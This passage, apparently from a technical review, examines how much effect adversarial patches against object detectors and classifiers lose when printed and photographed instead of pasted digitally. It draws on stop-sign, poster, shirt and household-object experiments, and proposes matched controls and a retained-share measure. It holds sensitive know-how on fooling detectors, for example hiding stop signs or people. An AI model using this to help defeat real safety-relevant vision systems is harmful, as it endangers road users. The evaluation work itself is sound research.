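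Pasting can also add an unusually sharp border. In a photograph, the lens and sensor spread most edges over several pixels, while the border of a pasted patch can be a single pixel wide. A printed patch has a border too, perhaps with a white margin or a thin shadow, but the camera softens it.

The direction of this bias is hard to predict. The unnatural edge might disturb the detector and make the attack look too strong, which a tester can check by pasting a grey control patch with the same edge. The edge may well also make a defence look better than it is against a print, because a program trained to find patches can learn to detect the edge.

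### Why random changes to the patch are not enough

Researchers commonly vary a patch's size, rotation and brightness at random, following EOT, and some then say they have simulated real conditions. The practice continues in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, which uses random scaling and rotation to represent changes in viewpoint, and random brightness and contrast to represent changes in lighting.

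But in any one photograph, the light on the sign has a particular strength, which software can estimate from the sign's pixels. The shaded sign in the example needs a contrast factor of 0.61, which a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 would never reach. A wider range would sometimes come close, but it would also put dark patches on sunlit signs and bright ones on shaded signs.

The type of change also matters. *We Can Always Catch You* found that prints were usually darker than their files, by about 30 levels on average, and imitated this by subtracting 30 from every value. Values of 200 and 50 become 170 and 20, which still differ by 150, so the patch gets darker without losing contrast. Together with some blur, this correction helped produce a patch that worked in print where an earlier version had failed, but such a crude imitation can still be a poor way to test a patch.

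These changes cannot reproduce some other physical effects at all. Random brightness alters the whole patch evenly, so it never produces the edge of a shadow or a spot of glare. Random rotation usually turns the patch within the image plane, so it does not imitate a print angled away from the camera.

Making the random changes larger does not help either. Cheng and colleagues made three patches with random colour changes and noise at 1, 3 and 10 times the usual strength, printed them and tested them at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The average success rates were 22%, 10% and 8%, probably because a patch optimised for many conditions that never occur is less effective in those that do. When they instead added a model of haze, camera blur and camera filters to their own method, its success rate in print rose from 22% to 65%.

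*AdvScene* objects more generally that random transformations improve how people make patches but don't solve the problem of evaluating them. Once a patch is up, its pattern is fixed, and its success depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings. An average over random transformations covers a mix of conditions that the programmer chose. It predicts performance on a real road only if those conditions are about as common there as in the code.

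### Changing the patch alone or the whole picture

Some researchers make their random changes after pasting, to the whole picture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) does this while making patches. With *G* for the geometric changes, its formula is

$$x'_{\text{aug}} = \text{clip}\big(\alpha \cdot G(x') + \eta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here *α* is a random brightness factor, *η* is random noise, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper presents these changes as a simulation of lighting, camera angle, shadows and reflections. But the same *α* multiplies the patch and everything around it, so it can imitate a shorter exposure or a duller day, but not a patch in the shade beside a sunlit road. If the software darkens the whole picture in the example by a quarter, the light area of the pasted patch goes from 200 to 150 and the white paint from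 149 to 112, which leaves the patch still brighter than the paint.

Changing only the patch has the opposite limitation. It can alter the patch relative to the scene, as ink and local shade do, but it doesn't reproduce the camera's effects on the rest of the picture. CAAP therefore uses both kinds of change, in the order they occur physically. It adjusts the contrast and brightness of the patch, pastes it, and then varies the brightness of the whole picture and adds noise to it. Liu and colleagues apply the last step to the whole picture because a real sensor records the scene with the patch already in it.

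Processing the whole picture, however, adds blur and noise to a photograph that already contains some from the camera that took it. This alone may make the detector miss more objects, as the rise for the random-noise patch of Wei and colleagues suggests. A fair test therefore has to process the unpatched photographs and the control patch in exactly the same way.

How the software chooses the adjustments to the patch also matters. In CAAP, a small network picks a new position, angle, contrast and brightness for every test photograph. This network is trained together with the patch, partly to make the attack succeed. An attacker could copy the position and angle by moving a sticker on the palm, but could not reprint the sticker with a different contrast for each hand. Unless the chosen contrast follows the real light, this makes the pasted attack look too strong. CAAP applies noise and brightness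 changes to the whole picture during training, but in its procedure for digital attacks, the software feeds the pasted picture directly to the recognition model.

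## Measuring the loss with matched pasted and printed tests

To measure the combined effect of the steps that pasting skips, a researcher has to test the same pattern twice, once as a file and once as a photograph of a print, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to do this systematically, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, and they introduced a measure of the loss that other researchers adopted.

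They added faint noise to whole pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and printed them flat on office paper, but did not test patches. Their figures are therefore not estimates of how much effectiveness a sticker or T-shirt loses in print, though their method needs few changes to work for patches.

### The experiment of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues made the noise in three ways. In each, no pixel could change by more than a fixed amount *ε*, the strength of the attack, which they set to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The one-step method computes

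$$X_{adv} = X + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Here *X* is the clean picture and *J* is a loss that rises as the classifier's probability for the true label falls. The method uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one level each, recomputing the gradient every time and keeping each pixel within *ε* of its original value. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier gave the lowest probability, so a picture of a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

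For each method and strength, they chose 102 pictures at random and printed the clean and adversarial versions on the same sheets, with QR codes in the corners. They used an office printer at 600 dpi and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. Software then located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. The ImageNet classifier Inception v3 labelled both the original files and the cut-out photographs.

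The phone pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light. The angle, distance and lighting were deliberately not controlled carefully, because variation in them might destroy noise that depends on exact pixel values. But the two versions of each picture were on the same sheets, so the printer, paper and camera were the same for both.

To measure the loss, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

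$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k)\,\big[1-C(X^k_{adv})\big]\,C\big(T(X^k_{adv})\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k)\,\big[1-C(X^k_{adv})\big]}$$

*C* is 1 if the classifier gives a picture its true label and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* stands for printing and photographing. The denominator is the number of successful digital attacks, meaning pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly with the noise. The numerator is the number of those pictures that it labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed. If the noise fools the classifier on 50 files and it labels the photographs of 20 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 40%.

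*T* can be any change to a picture. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same rate to compare photographs taken from different distances. Kurakin and colleagues also applied simulated changes one at a time to 1,000 pictures. At strength 16, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the successful adversarial examples made with the one-step and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods.

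These are the results for printing at strength 16. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier's top prediction was the true label. The last column is the destruction rate.

| Method | Clean files | Clean photographs | Adversarial files | Adversarial photographs | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
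| Least-likely-class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the pictures reversed the ranking of the three attacks. As digital files, the least-likely-class pictures were by far the most effective, with the classifier getting only 1% of them right, and the one-step pictures were the least effective. In photographs of the prints, the one-step pictures were the most effective and the least-likely-class pictures were the least. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

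Fainter one-step noise also survived less often, with a destruction rate of 61.1% at strength 2 compared with 12.5% for the stronger noise. The samples are small, though. A rate of 12.5% is consistent with 6 of 48 digital successes being destroyed, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The difference between 12.5% and 72.2% is still too large to be due to chance.

### Why the clean pictures matter

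Printing and photographing also lowered the classifier's accuracy on pictures without any noise. It fell from 85.3% to 79.8% in the one-step condition, and by 1 to 11 percentage points in all twelve combinations of method and strength. So the noise may not be the reason an adversarial picture stays misclassified in a photograph.

The one-step row shows a sign of this. Printing destroyed 12.5% of the digital successes, yet accuracy on the adversarial pictures hardly changed, going from 36.3% to 36.4%. Roughly as many other pictures must have gone from correctly to incorrectly classified. The destruction rate includes only the pictures that recover, and its formula doesn't use the photographs of the clean pictures.

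Subtracting the clean baseline gives a better estimate than the destruction rate of how much of the noise's effect survives in photographs. For the least-likely-class method, the noise lowered accuracy by 78.4 points in the files (79.4 minus 1.0) but by 11.1 points in the photographs (71.1 minus 60.0), so about 14% of the effect survived. The destruction rate of 72.2% implies 28%. For the basic iterative method, subtraction gives 45%, compared with 60% from the destruction rate. For the one-step method, the two estimates are close, at 89% and 87.5%.

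### What happened to the most confident successes

In another round, Kurakin and colleagues selected pictures by the classifier's output rather than at random. They chose 102 for which the classifier labelled the clean file correctly and the adversarial file wrongly, with at least 80% confidence. An attacker who can run the model would probably choose the same way, and might expect these pictures to survive printing best.

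With the iterative methods, images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence before printing survived being photographed worse than randomly chosen images did. At strength 16, the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that stopped fooling the classifier, rose from 72.2% for the random images to 87.5% for the high-confidence ones with the least-likely-class method, and from 40.4% to 60.0% with the basic iterative method. With the one-step method, it fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. The same pattern held at all four strengths. Kurakin and colleagues think iterative methods often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments to exact pixel values, which a photograph does not preserve.

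The preselected pictures were also easier to recognise, which may explain part of the rise. In the least-likely-class condition, the classifier got 95.8% of the clean photographs right, compared with 71.1% for random pictures, so the true label was more likely to return once the noise had failed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the destruction rate fell for the one-step pictures at strength 2, which were also easier (88.9% right, compared with 65.7%).

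Similarly, people who make patches often optimise many candidates and print only the one with the best digital score. The 2016 results are a good reason to print several, including some with middling digital scores. They don't prove that printing only the top scorer fails for patches, which are much coarser than faint noise.

### Controls for a patch

Unlike faint noise, a patch covers part of the object, so the test needs a control patch of the same size as well as a photograph of the bare object.

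In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) pasted adversarial patches onto the roofs and cargo beds of vehicles in computer-generated aerial images, and compared each patch with an unoptimised control design of the same size. They counted only images in which the detector found the vehicle without a patch. Four detectors missed 2.9% to 6.8% of these vehicles with the adversarial patches and 1.1% to 4.9% with the control. Depending on the detector, the control accounted for between about a third and nine tenths of the raw success rate. The share was highest for FCOS, which missed 5.3% of the vehicles with the adversarial patch and 4.9% with the control, so the pattern itself was responsible for 0.4 percentage points.

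The share of the loss that a control patch accounts for can also depend on the measure. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a pasted adversarial patch on the roof lowered a detector's mAP from 56.22% to 5.98%, and a random patch in the same place lowered it to 20.01%. The random patch therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. The paper attributes the fall in mAP mainly to the optimised patterns, which does not fit these numbers. That explanation fits the objectness scores better, since the adversarial patch reduced them by 72.59% on average and the random patch by 29.06%.

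The choice of control also changes the measured effect of the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues also attacked SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes. Their adversarial patch succeeded on 12.7% of the vehicles, the unoptimised design on 0.1% and a plain grey square on 8.2%. The net effect of the pattern is therefore 12.6 percentage points when measured against the unoptimised design and 4.5 when measured against the grey square.

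A control can even make an object easier to find. On a box truck, whose plain roof the model often failed to outline fully, a grey square improved the outline in 96% of the images. Measured against such a control, the adversarial patch's net effect is larger than its raw effect.

A grey patch shows the effect of covering the object, and a patch of random pixels shows the effect of adding texture as well. Turning the adversarial patch upside down keeps its exact colours and shapes, which makes it the strictest control, although it may also keep some of the attack's effect. Testers who have time for two controls should use a grey patch and a patterned one, both printed on the same material as the adversarial patch.

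### The procedure for a matched pair

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They used a useful rule for which photographs to count, under which an attack succeeded at a position only if the classifier read the bare sign correctly from the same distance and angle. They then drove towards the sign with a phone on the car and classified every tenth frame. For one combination of stickers and classifier, the success rate was 100% in the stationary test and 84.8% from the car. For another, it was 80% in the stationary test and 87.5% from the car.

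Exact matching is realistic only while the camera stands still, and a drive then shows whether the results also hold for a moving camera. For the stationary part, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the patch file, its printed size, its place on the object and the camera positions. Choose the detector, the threshold and the definition of success before looking at any results.
2. Put the camera on a tripod, lock its focus, exposure and colour balance, and photograph the scene without a patch.
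3. Hold a blank sheet of the right size where the patch will go, photograph it, and note the positions of its four corners in the picture.
4. Paste the patch into the clean photograph so that its corners fall on those four points.
5. Print the patch, fix it in the same place and photograph it without moving the camera.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the control patch.
7. Photograph the bare scene again. If the detector's score differs noticeably from the one in step 2, the light or the camera has probably changed, and the tester should start this scene again.
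8. Run the detector on all the pictures with the same software, image size and threshold.

Each scene then yields a clean photograph and four pictures with a patch: the adversarial patch and the control patch, each pasted and printed. Locking the exposure keeps the pictures comparable, but many cameras in use would adjust their exposure for a large bright patch. A tester can include that effect by repeating the series with automatic exposure.

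*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) used a simpler version of the test with "paper dolls", which are printed photographs with separately printed patches laid on top. Paper dolls make it easy to try many patches and sizes, but they leave out the real object.

### From counts to a retained share

The retained share is the effect of the printed patch divided by the effect of the same patch pasted, each net of its control. If *N* is the number of scenes in which the detector finds the object, then

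$$R = \frac{N_{\text{control, printed}} - N_{\text{patch, printed}}}{N_{\text{control, pasted}} - N_{\text{patch, pasted}}}$$

Suppose a tester photographs 100 scenes and gets these results. The figures are invented.

| Objects found in 100 scenes | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95 | 95 |
| Grey control patch | 90 | 90 |
| Adversarial patch | 20 | 70 |

The two numbers in the row without a patch match because both tests use the same clean photographs. Compared with no patch, the pasted patch hides 75 more objects and the printed patch hides 25 more, so the printed patch retains 25/75, or 33%, of the pasted patch's effect before any correction. But a grey square would also have hidden five of those objects in each test. Subtracting them from both counts lowers the retained share to 20/70, or 29%.

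The correction is small here because the grey patch has little effect, and the effect is the same in both columns. If the printed grey sheet reflected the sun and the detector found only 80 objects behind it, the printed pattern would account for only 10 of the missing objects. The retained share would be 10/70, or 14%, while the raw ratio would still be 33%. A tester would need to print the control as well as paste it to notice this difference.

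Calculating the destruction rate for this example requires assuming that the printed patch works only in scenes where the pasted one also worked. Then 50 of the 75 digital successes fail in print, so the destruction rate is 67%, which is 100% minus the retained share of 33%. If some of the 25 printed successes were in scenes where the pasted patch failed, the destruction rate would be higher, because more than 50 of the digital successes would fail in print. The retained share would still be 33%, because it counts all printed successes.

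A retained share can exceed 100% if the patch works better in print, and it can be negative if the detector finds more objects with the printed patch than with the printed control. The share is meaningless when the pasted patch has almost no net effect. Shrestha and colleagues measured an effect of 0.4 percentage points for FCOS, and with that as the divisor, a tiny change in the printed result would change the share greatly. It is therefore safer to publish all the counts next to the ratio.

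Even 100 scenes leave much uncertainty. Under the same assumption as before, 20 of 70 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 40%. With ten scenes and the same proportions, the result would be 2 of 7, with an interval of about 4% to 71%.

The formula also works with AP or average confidence in place of the counts, but different measures usually give different shares. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, average confidence fell by 0.07 with printed patches and by 0.31 with pasted ones, a raw ratio of 23%. The retained share cannot be calculated without a control patch.

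### How the comparison goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to paste the patch into one set of pictures and photograph the print somewhere else. The difference between the results then includes the effect of the change in location. A detector may have lower confidence on cars in a public dataset than on one car in an empty car park, and any patch will look more effective where confidence is already low. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, made their digital attacks on existing aerial and satellite images but filmed the printed patches in a desert, under noticeably different conditions.

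**Size.** An object of width *L* at distance *d* is *fL/d* pixels wide in the photograph, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 3,000, a print 30 cm wide at 5 metres is 180 pixels wide. If the software pastes the patch at a width of 240 pixels, the pasted patch covers 78% more of the picture than the print does, and some of the apparent loss from printing comes from this difference in size.

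Having two ways to check the distance is useful. Shrestha and colleagues placed a frame of printed markers around their model vehicles to recover the camera's position, but they reassembled the frame incorrectly, making its width 0.55 times its height instead of equal to it. They could still use the session because they calculated the distance from the known length of each vehicle and the focal length stored in the photograph.

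Using different measures in the two tests can also show a loss when the scores are identical. For the pasted test, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* averages each vehicle's percentage reduction in objectness. For the printed test, it divides the average score with the patch by the average score without it. Suppose a patch lowers one vehicle's score from 0.9 to 0.45 and another's from 0.1 to 0. The average reduction is 75% (50% for the first vehicle and 100% for the second), but the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.225, a reduction of only 55%. If both tests produced these scores, the printed patch would appear 20 percentage points less effective than the pasted one.

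The detection threshold can matter just as much. Shrestha and colleagues show three vehicles that a detector missed because of a pasted patch. The patch lowered the detector's scores for them from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, all three attacks would have failed. If a tester used 0.5 for the pasted pictures and 0.4 for the printed ones, the patch could seem to lose its effect in print even if the scores were identical.

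Kurakin and colleagues discarded a whole photograph when their software could not find all four QR codes. They write that this usually removed 3% to 6% of the pictures and never more than 10%. But the percentages for the least-likely-class method at strength 16 fit a total of only 90 pictures, not 102, so about 12 seem to be missing. The destruction rate of 72.2% then probably means that 52 of 72 digital successes failed once photographed, with about eight more digital successes among the missing pictures. Depending on how those eight turned out, the rate for the full set would be between 65% and 75%.

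That would not change their conclusions, but discarding photographs can do more harm in a test of patches. Testers tend to discard photographs with glare, blur or a slipped patch. A printed patch is likely to fail in those conditions, so leaving them out makes it look more effective than it is. Testers should decide in advance which faults justify retaking a photograph, retake the whole set for that scene when one occurs, and report how many sets they discarded.

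### How many placements are enough

Yuan and Zhang report 93.54% agreement between flat pasting and printed patches across their seven scenes. This figure is 100 minus the difference between the two overall success rates, so it does not show how often the two tests gave the same result on individual photographs. Averaging over many positions also hides the large errors that pasting made in close views from the side. Their more elaborate method, which builds the patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, reached 99.30% on the same measure.

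Matched pairs allow a better check than comparing overall success rates. For each pair, the tester can record whether the patch worked in both tests, only when pasted, only in print, or in neither. If 20 pairs work only when pasted and 20 others only in print, the overall success rates are identical, even though the pasted test gave the wrong result in 40 scenes. Sorting these pairs by distance and angle would show the conditions in which the pasted test tends to be wrong.

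The patch's position matters as well as the camera's. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a patch's performance depended heavily on where it was in the scene, so the retained share measured at one placement may be a poor predictor of the share at another.

More photographs from the same position do not solve this problem. Repeated shots reduce the effect of random camera noise, but they share the same angle, background and light. Shrestha and colleagues photographed a printed patch on two model vehicles and obtained 21 usable pairs within the range of heights they had simulated. The attack succeeded in none of them. For no successes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

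$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which gives 13.3% for 21 trials. Their simulated patch had succeeded 12.1% of the time, so they conclude, correctly, that the test was too small to show any loss in print. It was probably weaker still, since the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If extra shots from the same pose add no information, *n* is 7 and the upper limit is about 35%.

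## How much is lost on people, signs and household objects

In published ground-level comparisons, printed patches lose anywhere from none to nearly all of the effect they have when pasted digitally. Much of that range comes from how researchers set up the comparison. The patch often filled more of the picture in one test than in the other, or the two sets of pictures came from different places. Only one of the research groups below tested the same control patch both pasted and printed. Without such a control, a comparison gives only a raw ratio, not the share of the patch's effect that is retained in print.

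### Printed stop signs

Kurakin and colleagues had fooled a classifier with flat prints. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) tried to hide stop signs from a detector, Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 approaches to real signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame so that software could fit the same pattern to the sign in all 110. The software also scaled the pattern to the sign's brightness, a lighting correction that many later pasted tests lack. They used 60 frames to make the patterns and kept 50 to test them.

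Lu and colleagues made three patterns, each covering the whole face of the sign. The first had no limit on how much it could change the sign, and optimization stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation frames. The second used the same stopping rule but added a penalty for differing from a normal stop sign. The third kept the penalty but was optimized for a large fixed number of steps, and it came out much more extreme. They also tried confining the pattern to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally even when pasted digitally, and only on distant signs.

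Faster R-CNN missed almost every sign that had one of the three full-face patterns digitally pasted on it. It found 1 of 110 signs with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third, while it found every unaltered sign. Lu and colleagues then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign 30 inches wide and filmed it as they drove past. The detector found the sign in 65% of the frames with the first pattern, 43% with the second and 37% with the third.

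The only available baseline for those percentages, an ordinary stop sign that stood near the printed one, is poor. In the drives with the first pattern, Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in 58% of the frames, less often than the printed one. This doesn't show that the adversarial print made the sign easier to find, because the ordinary sign was only 20 inches wide, and against the sky the detector nearly always missed it unless it was close. In those drives, it found the ordinary sign in 29 of 106 frames against the sky and in 80 of 81 against trees.

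The frames with trees behind the sign therefore allow a much better comparison. The table includes only the brighter of the second pattern's two prints, because Lu and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary sign beside the darker one.

| Pattern (trees behind the sign) | Pasted: signs found | Printed: signs found | Ordinary sign found | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 45 | 58 of 81 | 80 of 81 | 28% |
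| Second | 6 of 45 | 16 of 37 | 34 of 37 | 56% |
| Third | 1 of 14 | 13 of 77 | 71 of 77 | 81% |

The most extreme pattern kept most of its effect in print, while the first lost most of it, although the two had scored about equally in the pasted test. The exact ratios are uncertain because the frames come from a small number of drives and neighbouring frames look alike. Lu and colleagues also suspect that poor contrast with the tree helped to hide the third sign.

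Printing weakened the attack most at close range. With the first pattern, Faster R-CNN found the printed sign in all 57 of the nearest frames, against both backgrounds, but found the pasted version in none of its 22 nearest frames. At long range against trees, the same print still hid the sign in 22 of 34 frames. A car approaching this sign would have missed it at first and then found it, which no one would have expected from the pasted frames.

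Lu and colleagues ranked the influences on success using a logistic regression, a model that estimates a probability from several factors at once, with a penalty that removes weak factors. The choice of detector mattered most, because patterns made for Faster R-CNN did not work well against YOLO. Whether the pattern was pasted or printed came second, and the distance to the sign came third. They give no coefficients, and the pasted and printed frames came from different drives. The ranking is a good reason to think printing mattered in 2017, but it doesn't show how much.

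### People holding posters and wearing shirts

The largest printed test on people is in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, where Wu, Lim and colleagues began by pasting patches onto COCO photographs. YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a grey patch and 10.7 with the patch they had made for that detector. Covering part of the person accounts for about 16 points of the drop, and the pattern for another 37. They also pasted in a piece of a Seurat painting, full of people and umbrellas, that looks rather like the adversarial patch. It lowered AP only to 43.4, so the resemblance explains very little of the patch's effect.

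They then printed ten patterns as posters and photographed each one in 15 locations, at two distances and two heights. Including photographs without a poster, they took 630 pictures. An attack counted as a success if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person.

The adversarial posters worked better than the control posters but not as well as the digitally pasted patches. Patterns that had done well when pasted generally did well in print. Wu and colleagues chart the poster results without listing the values, so the size of the loss from printing is hard to state exactly.

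How much of a patch's effect was lost in print clearly depended on the detector. Pasting the YOLOv2 patch, which was made without using R50-FPN, cut the AP of R50-FPN (a version of Faster R-CNN) from 82.2 to 21.5, while a grey patch cut it to 50.0. Against printed patches, R50-FPN was the most robust detector tested, and its performance fell only slightly. The pasted results therefore understated its robustness in print. FCOS, which doesn't use preset candidate boxes, was the easiest detector to fool with posters, even though none of the patches targeted it.

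One of the ten posters was the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It did poorly, which is strong evidence that the upright poster worked because of its particular pattern and not just because it was busy and colourful. The upside-down patch wasn't included in the pasted tests, so it can't be the control for calculating the share of the patch's effect that survives printing. The Seurat painting could be, since it was tested both pasted and printed, but the calculation would require the values behind the charts.

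Clothing adds folds and stretching. Wu and colleagues printed eight designs on shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and the back and at two distances, taking 360 pictures including controls. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. They did much worse against other detectors. FCOS, which posters fooled easily, was quite robust to the shirts. Smaller versions of the pattern were less effective than larger ones.

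The 50% success rate and the pasted AP of 10.7 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. When a detector detected the wearer, it often drew several boxes around parts of the body. This lowers AP, so the shirts looked more effective by AP than by success rate. A fair comparison would need the success rate of the same pattern pasted onto the same person in a plain shirt.

Wu and colleagues optimised one patch with random crumpling to simulate folds, but it did worse than the ordinary YOLOv2 patch on both posters and shirts. They think the distortions made the optimisation too difficult, since this patch was also weaker when pasted digitally. Leaving out all random changes except resizing also produced a weaker poster by AP, though the difference was smaller when they counted successes.

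### Five objects at half a metre

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, by Biton, Shams and colleagues, compares pasted and printed patches more cleanly. They photographed five objects from half a metre away and tested each with a digitally pasted patch and with the same patch printed as a sticker. They used DPatch against YOLOv3 and a later version, Robust DPatch, against Faster R-CNN. These are the detectors' confidence scores.

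| Object | YOLOv3: no patch | Pasted | Printed | Faster R-CNN: no patch | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The average falls from 0.97 without a patch to 0.66 with a pasted patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so the raw ratio of the printed patch's drop to the pasted patch's drop is 23%. These averages are rounded, and the ratio is about 20% when calculated from the ten individual results.

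The cup accounts for nine tenths of the total drop in confidence with printed patches. For the other four objects together, printed patches had only 3% of the effect of pasted ones, and both detectors were slightly more confident about the plant with a sticker on it than without. The result also depends on the choice of measure. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches would have hidden two of the ten objects (the cup and the plant, from YOLOv3), and the printed ones none.

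Biton and colleagues printed their stickers on heavy paper with an industrial Xerox printer that cost about $35,000, so a cheap printer is unlikely to explain their result. They took less care with the patches, which they made with the default settings of ART, a software library of standard attacks, and they describe no step that fitted the colours to the printer. Their result is good evidence that an off-the-shelf digital patch may not work when printed, but weaker evidence about patches designed for print.

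In the journal version, Biton and colleagues also tested naturalistic patches, which a generative network makes to look more like ordinary pictures. The target was a potted plant 60 cm from the camera, and they averaged ten runs for each detector. Faster R-CNN's confidence was 0.93 without a patch, 0.81 with a pasted patch and 0.90 with a printed one. The same three figures were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.86 for RetinaNet, and 0.72, 0.60 and 0.68 for SSD. The raw ratios of the printed patch's drop to the pasted patch's drop are therefore 25%, 60% and 33%. The drops are so small that a change of 0.01 in a printed score would move the ratio by seven or eight percentage points.

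None of these tests had a control patch. In later experiments by Biton and colleagues, the 4 cm wide patch covered about 15% of the rectangle around the cup but only about 2% of the rectangle around the plant. If the proportions were similar in the first test, a blank sticker might also have lowered the cup's score.

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, measured how much a blank square can affect a detector from 30 to 90 cm away. They put three naturalistic patches on a stop sign, along with plain white and black squares of the same sizes. A small research car with a camera ran the detector YOLOv5n, and they averaged the detector's confidence over 15 seconds and three positions on the sign.

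At 30 cm, the large adversarial patches lowered confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, but the large white square lowered it by 0.27, so the patterns added less than 0.1. The small adversarial patches lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while the small plain squares did not lower it, so the pattern accounted for nearly all of the fall. At 60 cm, the large black square lowered confidence by 0.15, more than any of the adversarial patches. D'Urso and colleagues published no results for pasted patches, so their experiment can't show whether patches lose effect when printed. It does show that plain covering could explain a fall as small as the 0.07 average in Biton and colleagues' printed test.

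Biton and colleagues concluded that attackers should optimise patches on the real object. Their method, PAPLA, projects a patch onto the object, photographs the scene, updates the patch using the photograph, and repeats. In the plant test, this lowered confidence to between 0.34 and 0.46, far below the scores with printed patches. But the improvement does not measure how much effect was lost through printing alone, because PAPLA optimised each patch for that particular object, camera and room, and a projector adds light while ink can only absorb it.

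The method also needs a still object with a suitable surface. Confidence fell to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only about 45% on blue and orange cups.

### Ink or camera

Wu and colleagues used their paper dolls, printed people wearing printed patches, to find out why posters were weaker than pasted patches. The dolls, made from 20 COCO photographs, did only slightly better than the full-sized posters against YOLOv2. Because the printouts looked very faithful, Wu and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and the camera's processing.

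The comparison does not support that conclusion, though it does make some other causes less likely. A doll has no real body behind the patch and no large sheet that might bend, so if dolls and posters perform about equally, those features probably matter little. But dolls and posters are both ink on paper captured by a camera, so the ink, the camera or both could explain how their results differ from those of pasted patches. The only evidence that the ink is not responsible is that the printouts looked good to a person, and a detector may be sensitive to colour shifts that a person would overlook.

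Another possible cause, listed by Wu and colleagues, is the unnatural edge of a pasted patch, which neither the dolls nor the posters have. The doll test is small enough that one picture changes a success rate by five percentage points. A detector may also find a printed person less easily than a real one, which would make the patches on the dolls look stronger.

A tester could separate the effect of the ink from the effect of the camera with one more set of pictures. They would measure the print's colours under neutral light, make a digital patch with those colours and paste it into the original 20 photographs. The difference in results between this patch and the original pasted one would come from the ink. Most of the remaining difference between the recoloured patch and the photographed dolls would come from the camera and the edges.

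Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to both printed colours and camera noise. They compared three patches with photographs of their prints and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed, but 78% also differed between successive photographs of an unchanged scene. For the camera in their confidence test, the two figures were about 99% and 90%.

At the pixel that changed most, a patch file and its print differed by 221 levels on average, while two photographs of the unchanged scene differed by 75. The gap between file and print is therefore probably much more than noise, although a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also produce a very large difference at a single pixel.

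In the journal version, Biton and colleagues also compared pictures with a patch to pictures of the bare object. The largest change at any pixel averaged 233 levels with pasted patches and only 49 with printed ones. But two photographs of an unchanged scene differed by 75 levels, and a colourful sticker should change a picture more than noise does, so they may have processed the two sets of pictures differently. If the figure of 49 is right, the stickers looked very pale or dim in the photographs, which could explain most of their weakness.

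### When the printed patch fills less of the picture

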